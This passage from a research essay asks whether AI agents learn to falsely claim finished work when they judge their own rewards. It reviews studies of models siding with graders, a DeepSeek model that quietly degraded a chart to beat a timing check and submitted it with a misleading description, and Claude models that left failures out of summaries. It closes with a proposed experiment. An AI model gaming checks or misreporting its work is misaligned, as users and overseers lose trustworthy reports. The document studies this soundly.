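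The documents could have made the models more obedient to authorities in general. To test this, Højmark and colleagues gave the models neutral questions of coding style on which two authorities disagreed. Over training, the models tended to side with the grader more, while their choices between other authorities changed little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their summary of the study, describes a similar result on a second honesty test, in which the model is penalized unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

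This is strong evidence that a model's reports can come to depend on what it thinks earns reward, but it doesn't show that self-judging is the cause. Højmark and colleagues varied the model's beliefs about an outside grader, and the trend appeared in a training run aimed at improving capabilities.

The effect also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not replicate the effect.

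One possible reason for the difference is the variety of the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, as *Physics of RL* also suggests. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, whereas skipping a difficult test helps only on tasks with tests. The prediction depends on the range of tasks and graders, so it would also apply to a model trained entirely by outside judges.

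DeepSeek v4 Pro behaved similarly on a more ordinary coding task. Researchers asked it to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how the chart looked, and to withdraw its work if it failed. They switched off the automated check. In one attempt, the model met the time limit by degrading the chart, reasoned that no check would catch this, and submitted the change as ready with a description that didn't mention the damage. Only 2 of 77 attempts contained such explicit reasoning, but changing the model's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability or credit for partial success changed how often it cheated.

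The researchers don't claim to know how much of the cheating is explained by the model's beliefs about the grader. When the model misdescribed its work, its reasoning often said only that it would now summarise what it had done, with no plan to deceive. The decision to cheat may therefore depend on beliefs about the grader, while the flattering summary may be more automatic.

Good habits can also carry over to new areas, though not reliably. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, trained an open model with 20 billion parameters on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, and it improved in areas that the training had not covered. Two other models showed much weaker effects. If false claims carry over just as unevenly, training with a flawed judge might lead one developer's agent to make them in general, and another's to make them only on tasks similar to those in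 training.

### Rival causes

Several other causes could produce the same false claims. They differ from self-reward in what else they predict:

| Rival cause | What it predicts that self-reward does not |
|---|---|
| Human raters prefer confident answers | Models trained only on human ratings also overclaim, most of all where people lack time to check |
| Weak tests | False claims cluster around whatever the tests leave out, even when no model judges the work |
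| Imitation of human reports | False claims are present before reinforcement learning and change little during it |
| Losing track of long tasks | Reports err in both directions, more so on longer jobs, and become accurate when the agent gets a list of what it did |

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence about human raters. After models were trained on rewards meant to reflect human approval, people found their answers more convincing, but the answers were no more accurate.

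ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later found serious faults in the set-up. One task was to answer questions about a long story, but the reward model never saw the story, and the policy saw an extract too short to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When the critics fixed these faults in one version of the experiment, used a newer model and gave it room to reason, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. The hacking was also absent when they restored the missing-text faults but kept their other changes, so those faults can't be the whole explanation. The critics did not repeat the tests with people.

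The critics still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original set-up also resembles the case that worries Greenblatt, where the model can't do the task and the grader can't tell. So although the set-up is poor evidence about ordinary human feedback, it may be fair evidence about feedback on work that nobody can check.

In Wen and colleagues' other task, the reward came from weak tests, with no model judge. Each program was run on only the two easiest tests for its problem, and people again found the resulting programs more convincing than they deserved. However, programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

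Imitation and reinforcement can both contribute to false claims. The model may first copy a phrase such as "I tested this" from people, and a lenient judge may then make the phrase more common by rewarding it. Reflection AI found that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning predicted much of its later behaviour, but that the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically during training. A developer could estimate how much imitation contributes by counting false claims before reinforcement learning starts.

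Losing track of the work may explain some false claims, such as those from an agent with hundreds of files to read, but it doesn't explain them all. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered immediately that it had not. The information was available to the agent, although the question may have prompted it to look. Forgetting also can't explain why older Claude models left failures out of their summaries when the failures were plain in a short transcript.

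He suggests that training may also have contributed by penalising long attempts or cutting them off, because Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window. That could explain why an agent stops early, but not why it says the work is complete.

If an agent learned its false claims from its own verdicts rather than from another source, they should be the ones it is worst at detecting, and unrelated judges should catch more of them than it does.

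### The experiment that would decide

The direct test is to train copies of one agent on the same tasks, changing only who decides the reward, and then count their false claims of completion. None of the studies described so far makes this comparison with an agent that does long tasks and reports on them. It would need at least four versions:

- The agent judges its own work, and the judge changes as the agent does.
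- A frozen copy of the starting agent judges the work.
- An unrelated model judges it.
- A program checks the true state of the task, which the researchers have recorded.

Each judge should see the agent's final message in half of the runs and only the finished work in the other half. If false claims become more common only when the judge reads the message, the judge is rewarding the claim itself. If they become more common in both halves, the wording is probably spreading along with other features of rewarded work.

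The program will also make fewer mistakes than the model judges, and the effect of this could be confused with the effect of independence. A fifth version should flip some of the program's verdicts at random until its error rate matches the self-judge's. Any remaining difference would come from the kind of mistakes the self-judge makes, not their number.

The final test should use new tasks that don't mention a grader. Researchers should report false claims as a share of unfinished tasks and as a share of all tasks, because the versions will probably differ in how many they finish.

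Random variation between runs could easily hide whether self-reward causes the false claims. The spread in admission rates across Feng and colleagues' 20 repeated runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 17 percentage points. At that level, detecting a 20-point difference between two versions would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 10-point difference would take about 45 of each (at 5% significance and 80% power).

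Researchers could first run a test that needs no training. They would take stored attempts that left a job unfinished, have each judge score them, and calculate Reflection's g for the false claims. If g is clearly higher when the agent is the judge than when an unrelated model is, that would be a good reason to run the full experiment.

If the self-judged agents overclaimed more than those with an unrelated judge, self-reward itself would be a cause. If both groups overclaimed equally and the program-checked agents overclaimed less, the cause would be lenient model judges in general. False claims might also rise among the program-checked agents, because a program that checks only results never rewards an agent for admitting that it failed. In that case, replacing the judge would not be enough, and developers would also have to reward accurate reports.
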